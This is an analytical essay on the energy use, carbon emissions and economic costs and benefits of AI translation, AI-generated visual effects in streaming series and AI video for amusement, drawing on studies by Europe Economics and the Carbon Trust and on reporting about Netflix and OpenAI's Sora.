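The AI model performs 30 billion calculations per word. Including overheads and a tiny share of training, the data centre uses 0.003 kWh for the whole document. The client's desktop computer uses slightly more, running for a minute and a half to upload the document and download the result. The total is 0.0067 kWh in the study's detailed results and 0.006 kWh in its summary. A human translator needs roughly 10,000 times as much energy by either figure.

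The energy estimate for AI could be far too low without changing the result. Thirty billion calculations per word may be too few for a large general-purpose chatbot. The study cites an estimate that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, uses 0.3 watt-hours to write about 375 words. At that rate, 50,000 words would take 0.04 kWh, still less than a thousandth of the figure for a human translator. Training adds little energy per word because the study spreads it over 104 trillion words. A model with the same training would use less energy per word than the translator's office even if it translated only 80 million words before its owner replaced it.

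The human side of the comparison is much less certain, because the electricity saved when a client stops using a translator depends on what happens next.

| What happens without the commission | Electricity saved |
|---|---|
| The firm gives up the translator's office space | 62.8 kWh |
| The office stays open but the computer is off | 14 kWh for a desktop, 5 kWh for a laptop |
| The translator does other work at the same desk | None |
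| The client would never have hired a translator | None |

The first row is reasonable in the long run, because firms will eventually rent, heat and light less office space if AI permanently reduces the amount of office work. The second row, which uses the study's own figures for computers, is more realistic for a single document, since a firm won't close its office because it loses one client. It may also be more accurate for translators who work from home. ATC (2025), the trade body for UK translation companies, criticises the study for "archaic notions of professional services".

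Europe Economics considered a broader alternative that would start from a person's average energy use and include the translator's home. Tomlinson and colleagues similarly attributed a share of a US resident's yearly emissions to a human writer. Europe Economics rejected this approach for two reasons. Energy used at home isn't part of what it takes to translate a document. And if the study counted the energy that translators use by spending their income, it would also have to count what investors in data centres do with their profits, which would make the analysis unmanageable.

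This seems right, since the translator's home uses energy with or without the commission. But the same reasoning is also grounds for discounting part of the office figure. Someone who loses a job usually looks for another, and if the new job is in an office, most of the electricity will be used there instead.

The economic gain also depends on what the translator does next. If the translator moves to other useful work, the economy gains 100 hours of labour, but most of the electricity saving disappears. If the translator finds no other work, the office space may eventually close, but the 100 hours produce nothing and the translator loses the income. An assessor therefore cannot credit AI translation with both the full energy saving and the full productivity gain, because they assume different outcomes for the translator.

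Many firms use AI to help a worker rather than replace one, so the follow-up includes a person in all six of its AI use cases. The savings are much smaller as a result. Copy-editing takes 3.09 kWh with AI and 3.62 kWh without it, while transcription takes 1.03 kWh with AI and 2.51 kWh without it. Translation isn't one of the six, but the same method can be applied to it. A translator who checks an AI draft twice as fast as they could translate the original needs 50 hours instead of 100 and uses about 31 kWh, of which the AI accounts for about 0.02%. The electricity saved therefore depends almost entirely on how many hours the draft saves, and a draft that takes longer to fix than to redo would increase electricity use.

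### Translations that nobody would have paid for

ATC objects on different grounds that replacing professional translators with AI is unlikely to save much energy at scale, because casual, recreational and non-professional translation drives the growth of data centres.

The study's numbers support the first half of this. At 500 words an hour, translating 104 trillion words in two years would take about 55 million people working full time. Humans would have translated at most a tiny fraction of that text, so most of it should be compared with no translation. The possible energy saving from professional translators is also small. If the UK had 50,000 full-time translators and they all gave up their offices, the country would save about 60 million kWh a year, a thirtieth of what moving broadcast viewers to streaming could add to energy use.

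Casual translation could be growing very quickly and still explain little of the growth in data centres. By the study's estimates, translating all 104 trillion words in a data centre would take about 3 million kWh a year, less than 1% of what a single 100-megawatt data centre uses. Even at the GPT-4o rate, the share would be around 10%.

AI translation can save electricity overall even if it rarely replaces a professional. With the full office figure, it does so if one document in about 9,400 would otherwise have gone to a human. If the only saving is a laptop's electricity, the share rises to one in 750. Both figures use the study's estimates for AI, and a model that uses more electricity would have to replace a professional more often.

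More importantly, much of the benefit comes from the extra translations. A mother who has recently moved to a country may be unable to read the letters from her child's school. A professional charging $30 an hour would need an hour to translate a 500-word letter, and she won't pay $30 to find out about a school trip. With AI she can read every letter. An energy account would show this only as added consumption, less than a tenth of a watt-hour per letter on a phone. Europe Economics leaves such uses out by holding the amount of translation constant, and ATC counts them as part of the problem. An assessment that included effects on people's lives would probably rank these uses near the top of the benefits.

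### Pay, mistakes and the purpose of a translation

Even when AI translation saves energy, the saving is worth little money. At the prices in the chatbot example, 62.8 kWh of electricity costs about $7.50 and the carbon another $5. A translator charging $30 an hour would earn $3,000 for the same document. As an environmental policy, AI translation would therefore offer a benefit of about $13 while moving $3,000 from one person to another.

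Translation is among the occupations most exposed to text generators, so translators are probably among the freelancers who have already lost work. Those who keep their clients may also earn less. If an AI draft cuts the time for a job by 40% and the client cuts the fee by 60%, hourly pay falls by a third. Some translators will find enough extra jobs to make up the difference. Others will leave the profession, which could make it harder to find someone qualified to check the drafts, particularly in less common languages.

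AI and human translation are comparable services only if their quality is similar. Europe Economics warned in 2025 that AI translations were worse than human ones. They might be enough to get the gist of a document, but a client who wanted to publish it or use it as a contract would probably still need a human translator. The firm's follow-up study doesn't assess the quality of AI work either. Models have improved a lot since the first study, and the gap may now be small for widely spoken languages, but it is likely to be wider for languages with little written text to learn from.

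Even a low average error rate is weak evidence that a translation service does little harm, because some mistakes are much more serious than others. In a hospital leaflet, an awkward phrase is harmless, but leaving out "not" in "do not take with alcohol" could kill someone. In a contract, translating "must" as "may" can make an obligation optional. Human translators make such mistakes too, so an assessor should count only the additional ones, as with the helpline. But a professional can ask what an ambiguous sentence means before translating it, and can be held responsible for the translation. The alternative to AI also varies within a hospital. At three in the morning, with no interpreter available, a doctor may have to choose between an AI translation and hand gestures, and the AI is probably safer. Using AI to explain a planned operation would be much harder to justify if an interpreter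 could come the next day.

A tourist's menu is an easy case. The tourist would never have hired a translator, so there is no office electricity to save, and translating 200 words on a phone uses a few hundredths of a watt-hour. No translator loses any income. If the AI gets a dish wrong, the tourist has an odd lunch. The tourist gains a little, the costs are close to zero, and nobody needs a study to approve it. (Someone with a nut allergy should still ask the waiter.)

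An asylum application is very different. A human translator would need ten hours and about 6.3 kWh to translate a 5,000-word statement from the applicant, so using AI could save up to $1.26 in electricity and carbon, plus a $300 fee. But officials often judge a claim partly by whether the applicant's accounts agree with each other. If the translation gives the wrong month for an arrest, or calls a cousin a brother, an honest applicant can seem to be lying. The applicant may not be able to read the translation and correct it.

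Valuing a wrongful refusal at $1 million is arbitrary, and probably low for someone who faces torture or death. With that value, the energy saving would justify using AI only if it raised the chance of a wrongful refusal by less than one in 800,000. Including the fee raises the limit to about one in 3,300. Nobody could establish such a low risk by testing the AI on a few hundred files. Many people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think an applicant is entitled to a fair hearing whatever it costs. Multi-criteria analysis suits that view better than a dollar total does, because it can include minimum requirements.

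The answer changes again if the applicant has no lawyer and no money. Without AI, the statement might reach officials in a language they can't read, or the applicant might miss a deadline in a letter they couldn't understand. An AI translation could improve the applicant's chances considerably. But this justifies using AI only while no translator is available, and a government that saves $300 by not providing one shouldn't treat the lack of a translator as unavoidable.

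AI and a human translator can also share the work. An asylum file may contain 50,000 words of messages, police reports and letters, but the claim may rely on perhaps 5,000 of them. AI can roughly translate the whole file for the lawyer, and a human can translate the parts that matter and any page the lawyer has doubts about. This would save up to nine-tenths of the office electricity and most of the fee. The AI could still mistranslate a crucial message so badly that the lawyer sets it aside. The lawyer would also have to choose a service that keeps the file confidential, since a leak could endanger the applicant's family.

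## AI-generated effects in a streaming series

Effects studios already do most of their work on computers, so AI replaces other computing as well as people's time. The Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) compares the emissions of the old and new methods for one real scene. The BBC, Spotify, Sky and Netflix funded the research through DIMPACT, a coalition of media companies.

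The Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, describes its views as independent, and outside experts reviewed drafts. But Netflix, at least, has a large stake in AI effects, and the scene comes from a production where AI had already worked. One success can't show how AI effects usually perform, and the Carbon Trust warns against generalizing from it.

The crew filmed a fast-moving scene against a plain background. An effects studio used AI to replace the background with a more complex setting that would have been difficult to film. The functional unit is the finished scene, which is 53 seconds long at 24 frames per second in 4K resolution. Conventional effects were the studio's backup plan, which makes them a more believable counterfactual than most.

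### Two ways to change a background

In the conventional process, artists build the new setting as a 3D model and light it. Computers then render it, which means calculating what the camera would see in every frame. Finally, the artists combine the result with the filmed footage and adjust the colours.

In the AI process, the artists restyled selected frames with an image generator. They generated some background video with cloud services and the rest with open models on the studio's own workstations. They made all of it at 720p, which has a ninth as many pixels as 4K, then enlarged the chosen clips with an AI upscaler. They still had to combine the layers by hand.

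For both processes, the Carbon Trust counted the manufacture of the workstations and the artists' computers, and the electricity they used. For AI, it added the data centres and a share of the models' training. It left out filming and other steps that would be the same either way. The studio had measured the workstations' electricity use for the AI version, but could only estimate the rendering from similar recent projects.

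| | AI, as made | AI, three times the clips | Conventional, low | Conventional, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated clips | 2,137 | about 6,400 | – | – |
| Workstation hours | 2,935 | 8,805 | 66,145 | 201,248 |
| Workstation electricity | 794 kWh | 2,381 kWh | 16,791 kWh | 51,087 kWh |
| Emissions, average US grid | 900–2,100 kg CO2e | 2,000–5,500 kg | 8,500 kg | 25,000 kg |

The workstations draw about a quarter of a kilowatt in both processes, so the difference in energy use comes from how long they run. The finished scene has 1,272 frames, so the conventional estimate works out at 52 to 158 hours of computing per finished frame. Much of that time is spent on discarded versions, because the computers have to render a shot again when a producer asks for a change. Generating a clip with AI took about two hours on average on a workstation, and each clip contains many frames.

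Artists who use AI also discard most of the clips they make. The studio upscaled only 87, about one in 25. A director may well ask for more clips if they are cheap and quick to make, so the Carbon Trust included a case with three times as many. If its figures scale linearly, the studio would have had to make about five times as many clips as it did for AI to match the lowest conventional estimate, assuming the highest figure for training. Assuming the lowest, it would have had to make about 15 times as many.

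Upscaling may account for part of the advantage. The conventional estimate assumes rendering at full 4K resolution, while the AI clips started at 720p. If a studio could render at a lower resolution and upscale the result to an acceptable quality, the conventional figure would fall too. The Carbon Trust didn't test this combination.

### Who should answer for the training

As with the chatbot's page of text, the scene's share of the training emissions depends on a guess about the model's total use. The assessor also has to choose how to divide the emissions among those uses.

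Dividing training emissions equally between clips is simple, but it ignores how much energy each clip takes to generate. If two clips share 60 kg of training emissions and one takes five times as much energy as the other, an equal division gives each clip 30 kg, while a division by energy gives them 10 kg and 50 kg. The Carbon Trust prefers to divide by energy, mainly because it gives users a stronger reason to choose shorter clips and lower resolutions. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns incentives, and neither method is uniquely correct.

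The guess about total use matters much more. For the open models on the studio's workstations, the Carbon Trust tried three sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | Training emissions | Clips all users make in a year | Training share per kWh of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 tonnes | 420 million | 0.001 kg |
| Middle | 100 tonnes | 42 million | 0.026 kg |
| High | 500 tonnes | 4.2 million | 1.28 kg |

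The highest share is about a thousand times the lowest. For the 794 kWh the workstations used, training adds 1 kg under the low assumptions, about 20 kg under the middle ones and about 1,000 kg under the high ones. This difference accounts for most of the gap between 900 and 2,100 kg. For cloud services, the Carbon Trust assumed that training adds 10% to 100% to the emissions from running the model. Training makes up 12% of the scene's emissions in the middle case and 57% at the top of the range.

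The evidence behind these assumptions is thin. The middle estimate of users comes from the monthly downloads of one open model, although one download could serve a whole studio or never be used. The training figures come from text models, because nobody has published any for video. The Carbon Trust asked all the leading developers for data and received no substantive reply.

Which end of the range to use depends partly on the decision. A studio considering an existing open model for one more scene won't change how much energy went into training it, so the low figure is closer to what its choice adds. A company that plans to use such models in hundreds of programmes helps give developers a reason to train the next model, so it should count a share of the energy used to train it.

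### When the difference disappears

Even the highest AI figure, 5,500 kg, is below the lowest conventional one on the US grid. But the difference is no longer clear in another case the Carbon Trust describes, in which a British team chooses between rendering on its own workstations and generating all its video at 1080p in US data centres.

A kilowatt-hour of electricity causes 0.22 kg of CO2e emissions in the UK and 0.41 kg in the US, so rendering with the same amount of energy causes lower emissions in the UK. A 1080p clip takes nearly five times as much energy as a 720p clip, although it has only 2.25 times as many pixels.

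The number of attempts also affects emissions. At the Carbon Trust's emission rates, rendering in Britain would emit roughly 5,000 to 15,000 kg, and generating 6,400 eight-second clips in the US would emit 4,800 to 8,700 kg. Generating only the 2,137 clips that the studio made would emit 1,600 to 2,900 kg. A team that gets the shot right in few attempts would therefore probably still emit less with AI.

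All the cloud figures are also based on one study of one small open model. Commercial video generators could be much larger, and their owners don't publish energy figures.

### Scenes that nobody would have rendered

The Carbon Trust distinguishes between using AI to replace another way of making a video and using it to make something that would not have been made without it. In the second case, all the emissions are additional. If the studio would otherwise have kept the plain background, the AI scene would have added 900 to 2,100 kg of emissions instead of saving at least 6,400 kg.

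Netflix's 2025 series *El Eternauta* includes an AI-generated shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene in its series* reports that co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than with traditional methods, and that it would otherwise have been too expensive to make. If it would have been too expensive, nobody would have spent the extra hours, so AI didn't save them. An assessor should instead count the better scene as the benefit.

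The same doubt applies to a more recent claim. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Netflix made 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment* "twice as fast and at half the cost". But the Carbon Trust uses realistic historical scenes in documentaries as an example of footage with no plausible alternative, because the budget would never have covered them without AI. If Netflix would not otherwise have paid for these scenes, the AI footage was an added expense, not a saving.

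A studio can make some additional scenes with AI and still reduce its emissions overall. With the least favourable figures for AI (2,100 kg against 8,500 kg), about one in four of its AI scenes must replace a rendered one. With the most favourable figures, one in 28 is enough. This assumes that all the scenes resemble the one in the case study and that the extra scenes don't lead to more filming. AI could also reduce filming, for example by replacing a helicopter shot, which might save more emissions than any change in the effects studio.

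### Cheaper effects

The Carbon Trust says it doesn't address jobs, electricity prices, resource use or noise. It doesn't give the cost of the scene either. At 12 cents per kWh, the electricity to render it would cost about $2,000 to $6,100, so saving power is unlikely to be the main attraction of AI, and saving time matters more to a studio with a deadline.

Netflix gives the clearest public evidence on costs, though the figures come from its executives and it hasn't published a breakdown. Gerut reports that Netflix's partners had used generative AI in about 300 titles by July 2026, mostly after filming. They used it for crowds, battles and opening shots, some of which they would otherwise have scaled back. Sarandos expects the company to spend most of the savings on more programmes. This would be a rebound effect, because new programmes also need sets, travel and crews. The extra programmes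 would also benefit viewers and create work for some film workers.

Cheaper effects should matter most to producers who can't afford them now. According to Film Stories, *El Eternauta* had a budget of $15 million, probably a fraction of the cost of one episode of the *Star Wars* series *Andor*. But Netflix backed the series, so its makers weren't small producers in the ordinary sense. Independent film-makers with one workstation would be a better test, and open models like those in the case study do give them effects that used to require a large team.

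Cloud services may become too expensive for casual users and small producers. The Carbon Trust points out that investors currently subsidise AI video, and that OpenAI withdrew its generator Sora earlier in 2026. If prices rise to cover the full cost, these users will probably leave first. A downloaded model is safer because its developer can't raise the price of running it.

### Consent and copyright

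An AI effect may harm people who never worked on the programme, which is an externality. Developers train video models on large collections of existing footage, and artists whose work is included may not have agreed to this or been paid. A map of AI uses in film and television from Queen Mary University of London lists the lack of a royalty system for digitally reproduced work among the concerns in design and effects, along with privacy in collections of faces and images.

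Consent is probably easier to handle in the case study than in many other uses, since the studio changed a background rather than an actor's face. There is still the question of whose footage trained the model. A cost-benefit analysis could in principle include an unpaid royalty as a dollar amount. Permission to copy an actor's face fits better as a minimum requirement, because most people wouldn't accept copying a face without it just because the scene was cheap.

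Copyright also makes the other effects harder to study. US law protects only work with a human author, so a studio that says a machine made a shot may weaken its copyright claim. Politano (2026) argues in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that media companies say little about their AI use partly for this reason and partly because they fear a public backlash. Researchers therefore can't easily compare employment at studios that use a lot of AI with employment at those that don't.

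### What has happened to film jobs

Politano finds that the US film and television industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of the total. Production jobs in Los Angeles fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University.

It is much less clear that AI caused the decline in Los Angeles. eWeek describes the *El Eternauta* shot as the first generated footage in a Netflix original, and the series came out in April 2025, two and a half years after the decline began. Studios were also merging, moving production abroad and losing viewers to social media. Otis College (2026) found little evidence that AI had displaced creative workers on a large scale in California. The jobs most exposed to AI there had grown faster than jobs in the rest of the economy. The report attributes the decline to restructuring and the state's high costs.

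Worldwide figures for effects work support the same conclusion, at least up to the middle of 2025. VFX Voice reports that the effects and animation business grew by 9.3% in the second half of 2024 and shrank by 7.6% in the first half of 2025, a net gain of 1%. IBC gives the 1% as growth in the global workforce. The global workforce held steady while Los Angeles had heavy losses, which suggests that work moved more than it disappeared, though the figures cover different jobs and periods.

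Politano suspects AI has played some part, because every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment grows. AI could explain this pattern, but competition from social media would produce a similar one.

Most of the reassuring evidence is already old. *The Limits of Disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often overstate how far AI replaces effects artists or produces finished shots. But it analysed news articles from the first half of 2025, and a year later Netflix counted its AI titles in the hundreds.

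The latest news is ambiguous too. Disney is reportedly cutting thousands of jobs, and some reports link the cuts to AI. In *What Disney layoffs tell us about the future of jobs* (Cameron, 2026), film historian Kate Fortmueller sees them as part of a contraction that followed the television boom of 2013 to 2022. At a conference in October 2026, one effects executive said that studios would need artists for the foreseeable future to manage the change to new tools (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). But executives have a reason to reassure the artists they employ, and studios could still need fewer artists than they do now.

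So AI probably doesn't explain most of the losses since 2022, but it could still cause large losses in the future. An assessor can't tell from national statistics whether AI reduced the artists' work on a particular scene. The assessor needs to know how many hours they worked with AI and how many they would have worked without it. The studio gave the Carbon Trust both numbers, one of them an estimate, but the published results include only the workstation hours.

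### One saved hour, two effects

When AI reduces the hours artists work, it cuts both the emissions from their computers and their pay. The Carbon Trust puts the footprint of an artist's computer at 0.14 kg of CO2e an hour on the US grid. If AI saves 1,000 hours of work on a scene and artists earn $50 an hour, emissions from their computers fall by about 140 kg, worth about $28 at $200 a tonne, and the artists lose $50,000 in pay.

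As with the translator in the Europe Economics study, both effects largely disappear if the artists move to another project.

Rendering is different because most of the hours saved are machine time. The AI process avoided at least 63,000 workstation hours, and computers can render overnight unattended. Saving that electricity would not in itself eliminate artists' jobs, but some of those jobs depend on the same step as the rendering. The computers had less to render because nobody did the skilled work of building and lighting a full 3D setting. Duke University notes that IATSE, the union for film crews, accepts AI as a tool so long as its members don't lose jobs. A studio could meet that condition by giving the artists more scenes to make, though each extra scene would reduce the carbon saving.

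The carbon saving is modest in money terms. It ranges from 6,400 kg on the least favourable figures to 24,100 kg on the most favourable, worth $1,300 to $4,800 at $200 a tonne. The higher value equals about 96 hours of an artist's pay in the example above. If AI removes more work than that, the lost pay exceeds the climate benefit, although the studio's gain offsets the lost pay in a cost-benefit total.

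A studio that mainly wants to cut emissions could instead run the same conventional render on French electricity. At the Carbon Trust's rates, this would cut the render's emissions by about 70% compared with average US electricity. On the figures least favourable to AI, using AI cuts them by about 75%. The render would take just as long in France, and artists would still have to build the setting.

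## AI video made for amusement

A studio can compare an AI scene with the render it replaces. Someone who asks for a video of their cat conducting an orchestra would almost never have hired animators to make one, so all the emissions are additional. The main benefit is enjoyment, which is hard to value.

OpenAI's Sora app, the best-known product of this kind, lasted less than seven months. It launched on 30 September 2025 as a place to make and share short AI videos. The model behind it, introduced in OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), generates dialogue and sound effects to match the pictures. The news agency AP (2026) reports that the company wanted some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

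The app grew to about a million users, but the number soon fell to about 500,000 and never recovered. Sora cost around $1 million a day, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and use the computing power for coding and business products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power at the time. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the end of developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

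Sora may return as a tool for professional film-makers. *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (The Information, October 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to bring it back. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, added that the company was negotiating with a start-up that would sell it to film-makers, but they hadn't agreed terms.

People kept making AI videos after Sora closed. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) argues that most viewers were already watching them on Instagram and TikTok, and that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou already had better models. Meta's Vibes, a feed of only AI videos, was still running in spring 2026, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. The tools have also improved. In September, Kuaishou began testing Kling 4.0, which makes 30-second clips in 4K (钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*).

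### The energy in a clip

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, measured the energy that seven open models use to make a clip. They ran each model at its default settings on an NVIDIA H100 chip, with 50 different prompts. The last column of the table shows their energy figures multiplied by the average US emissions rate, 0.41 kg of CO2e per kWh.

| Model | Resolution | Clip length | Energy per clip | Energy per second of video | Emissions from electricity |
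|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 512 × 512 | 1.6 s | 0.14 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 0.06 g |
| LTX-Video | 704 × 512 | 5.0 s | 3.7 Wh | 0.7 Wh | 1.5 g |
| CogVideoX-2B | 720 × 480 | 6.1 s | 9.7 Wh | 1.6 Wh | 4 g |
| CogVideoX-5B | 720 × 480 | 6.1 s | 25 Wh | 4 Wh | 10 g |
| Mochi 1 | 848 × 480 | 2.8 s | 52 Wh | 19 Wh | 21 g |
| WAN2.1, small | 1280 × 720 | 5.4 s | 90 Wh | 17 Wh | 37 g |
| WAN2.1, large | 1280 × 720 | 5.4 s | 415 Wh | 77 Wh | 170 g |

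The large WAN2.1 model uses nearly 3,000 times as much energy per clip as AnimateDiff. But the clips differ in length and sharpness, and the researchers deliberately didn't judge how good they look, so the table's per-clip figures aren't directly comparable. The small WAN2.1 model was the most downloaded text-to-video model on the sharing site Hugging Face at the time. It uses 90 Wh per clip, enough for about 300 chatbot answers at 0.3 Wh each.

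Video takes so much energy because of the way these models work. WAN2.1 starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of 50 steps. It treats the clip as a set of patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and about four frames, and in every step it compares each patch with all the others. For a 5.4-second clip (81 frames) at 720p, the number of patches is

(1 + 81/4) × 720/16 × 1280/16 = 76,500

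Doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of comparisons. Generating a clip that is twice as long therefore takes about four times as much energy, and doubling both the height and width takes about 16 times as much. Halving the number of steps only halves the energy. When Delavande and colleagues tested these predictions on the small model, the measured energy differed from them by between 2% and 12% on average.

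The Carbon Trust built on this work to estimate the whole carbon footprint of a clip from the small WAN2.1 model. Its estimate for 5.4 seconds of video at 720p on the US grid is 50 to 100 g of CO2e. Electricity for the chips and the rest of the server accounts for 37 g. The estimate also covers manufacturing the hardware and a share of the model's training, and assumptions about training explain most of the range.

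Commercial models could use much more or much less energy than this. They may be larger, and the large version of WAN2.1 uses more than four times as much energy as the small one. But Delavande and colleagues used public software without the usual efficiency measures. Reusing earlier calculations can make the model up to 1.62 times as efficient, and less precise arithmetic can make it about 1.27 times as fast, so together they might halve the energy used.

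Clips have also become longer since those measurements. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that 15 to 30 seconds, with sound, is now standard. If energy still grew with the square of the length, a 30-second clip from the small model would take nearly 3 kWh. In 4K it would take over 200 kWh, which would cost about $27 at 12 cents per kWh. Companies that sell clips for cents a second can't be working this way. They more likely generate at low resolution and enlarge the result, or compare each patch only with its neighbours.

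Prices give a rough upper limit on the electricity used to make a video. Vidu Q4, a Chinese model, costs as little as 0.09 yuan per second, a little over one US cent. At that rate, a 5.4-second video sells for about 7 cents, which would buy less than 600 Wh. Actual use is probably far lower, because the 7 cents also has to pay for chips and staff. But launch prices may be below cost, in which case they set no limit.

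Some AI videos are made with code from a general-purpose model instead of with a video model. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026) describes people asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write code that draws and edits an animation. One promotional video made this way cost $2. Nobody seems to have published the energy used, and the figures for WAN2.1 don't apply to this method.

Estimates of the emissions from AI video are highly uncertain. Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advert for 2025 reportedly required 70,000 generated clips. The Carbon Trust cites an estimate of 27 tonnes of CO2e for the advert, but shows that different assumptions about each clip's length and energy use give 2.6 tonnes.

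### Two cents of carbon

If a clip causes 100 g of emissions, the damage comes to 2 cents at a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne. Across the range of $32 to $874 a tonne, it would be between 0.3 and 9 cents. A typical petrol car emits 100 g in about a quarter of a mile.

A billion clips cause 100,000 tonnes of emissions, about as much as 6,700 US residents emit in a year, and $20 million of damage. At 90 Wh each, they would use about a tenth of the electricity that a 100-megawatt data centre uses in a year. A billion clips is a plausible number, given that Instagram has 3 billion monthly users. But the damage is still 2 cents a clip, so a clip that is worth making on its own is still worth making when a billion are made. The larger the number of clips, the more important it is to estimate the average clip's value correctly.

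Watching a clip also uses electricity, about 0.4 Wh for 5.4 seconds on a television, based on Europe Economics' figures for streaming. After about 230 views, watching the clip has used as much electricity as generating it did. A phone uses much less. Most of the electricity used for viewing isn't additional, since people would otherwise have been scrolling through other videos.

OpenAI's costs were much larger than the carbon cost. At $1 million a day for 500,000 users, Sora cost about $2 per user per day, or $60 a month. If each user made ten clips a day (an invented number, and surely too high for most people) at 100 g each, the carbon would have cost 20 cents per user per day. A charge for emissions might have brought the closure forward slightly, but the running costs were already a much stronger reason to close the app.

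Whether a clip is worth making therefore depends mainly on how much people enjoy it and what other harm it does. A private joke between friends can easily be worth more than the 2 cents of harm from its carbon emissions. But when clips are free, people have no reason to skip the ones they value at less than that. Someone who generates 40 versions of a joke may barely look at the last 30. So the average clip may be well worth its emissions while many clips aren't.

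### What enjoyment is worth

Economists usually value a pleasure by what people would give up for it. Willingness to pay is the most that someone would pay to have something, and willingness to accept is the smallest payment they would take to go without it. If a person would pay up to 30 cents for a clip and the price is 10 cents, their consumer surplus is the difference, 20 cents. If the clip is free, their surplus is the full 30 cents.

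People generally want more money to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it, so asking what they would accept tends to produce a higher value than asking what they would pay. For example, a student who is short of money might refuse to pay $5 a month for a video generator but also refuse $5 to give it up.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used willingness to accept to value generative AI. In an online experiment, they offered a sample of Americans different payments to give up generative AI for a month. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that access was worth an average of $98 a month to users. Multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, this gives a consumer surplus of about $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the leading AI companies.

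This is good evidence that a free or cheap service can be worth far more than its revenue. It is weak evidence about AI video, because the $98 covers everything people did with generative AI, including work and homework, and few of them were making videos in 2024. But even a small share of that value would cover the cost of the carbon. If video accounted for 1% of it, the average user would gain 98 cents a month, enough to cover the carbon from 49 clips at 2 cents each.

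By the same figure, Sora would have to be worth nearly two-thirds as much to its users as all generative AI was in 2024 to justify its cost of $60 per user per month. That seems unlikely, since half its users abandoned it within months. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two numbers describe different groups of people.

The larger problem is that a person's willingness to accept depends on what everyone else is doing. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much users would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students stayed on. They then asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, for other students to deactivate as well. Participants had a reason to answer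 honestly because the researchers could carry out their choices.

| Average user's valuation, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |

A conventional study would report only the first row, which values TikTok at $59 for the average user. The second row suggests that the average user would be better off if the platform didn't exist. Both can be true, because someone who leaves alone misses the jokes and gossip that everyone else is sharing. Part of the payment they would need to leave therefore compensates them for a loss that the platform itself creates.

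This result matters most for AI video on a shared feed. A student may watch AI clips mainly because friends talk about them, and would need to be paid to stop even if the whole group would rather do something else. The result has little bearing on a father who makes a cartoon of his daughter's stuffed rabbit and shows it only to her. Sora doesn't look like much of a trap, since users found it easy to leave, but AI videos also appear on Instagram and TikTok, which people may find harder to leave.

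The students also don't represent all users, and they valued whole platforms over four weeks when people had made most of the videos. A direct test would ask people what they would pay, alone and as a group, for a feed with AI videos and for the same feed without them.

Until someone does this, uncertainty about the value of enjoyment will be far larger than uncertainty about carbon. The two measures for TikTok differ by $87 per user, which equals the carbon cost of 4,350 clips. An assessor who narrowed the footprint estimate from 50–100 g to 70–80 g would still not know whether the benefit is positive.

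### Fakes, lost hours and other people's income

A clip that a user enjoys making may harm someone who never used the app. AP describes a spread of non-consensual images and realistic deepfakes, which are fake recordings of real people. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures, including Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, only after their estates and an actors' union complained.

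A few serious cases can outweigh the harm from carbon emissions. If a humiliating fake does $10,000 of harm to its victim, one such fake in every 500,000 clips would do as much harm as the emissions from all of them. At that rate, a billion clips would mean 2,000 victims. Nobody knows the actual rate, partly because many victims never find out who made the video, and some never see it.

It also seems wrong to justify this harm by other people's enjoyment. Few people would accept a fake sex video of a schoolgirl because half a million strangers enjoyed their cat videos. It is better to treat consent as a minimum requirement, as with an actor's face in a studio production. A generator that can't meet that requirement should be redesigned or withdrawn, even if its emissions are low.

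Lost trust is a more diffuse harm, because no single clip causes much of it. When anyone can make a convincing fake, viewers have less reason to believe a real video of a crime, and the person filmed committing it can claim it was made with AI. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* quotes Sam Gregory, director of the human rights group Witness, who welcomed the closure but was angry that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of harm. OpenAI had published a post about using Sora safely the day before it announced the closure, which supports his view.

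Watching video for amusement also takes time, sometimes more than people want to spend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and scrolled for three hours one Saturday before deleting it (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*). This is only an anecdote, though Altman was planning a competitor to TikTok.

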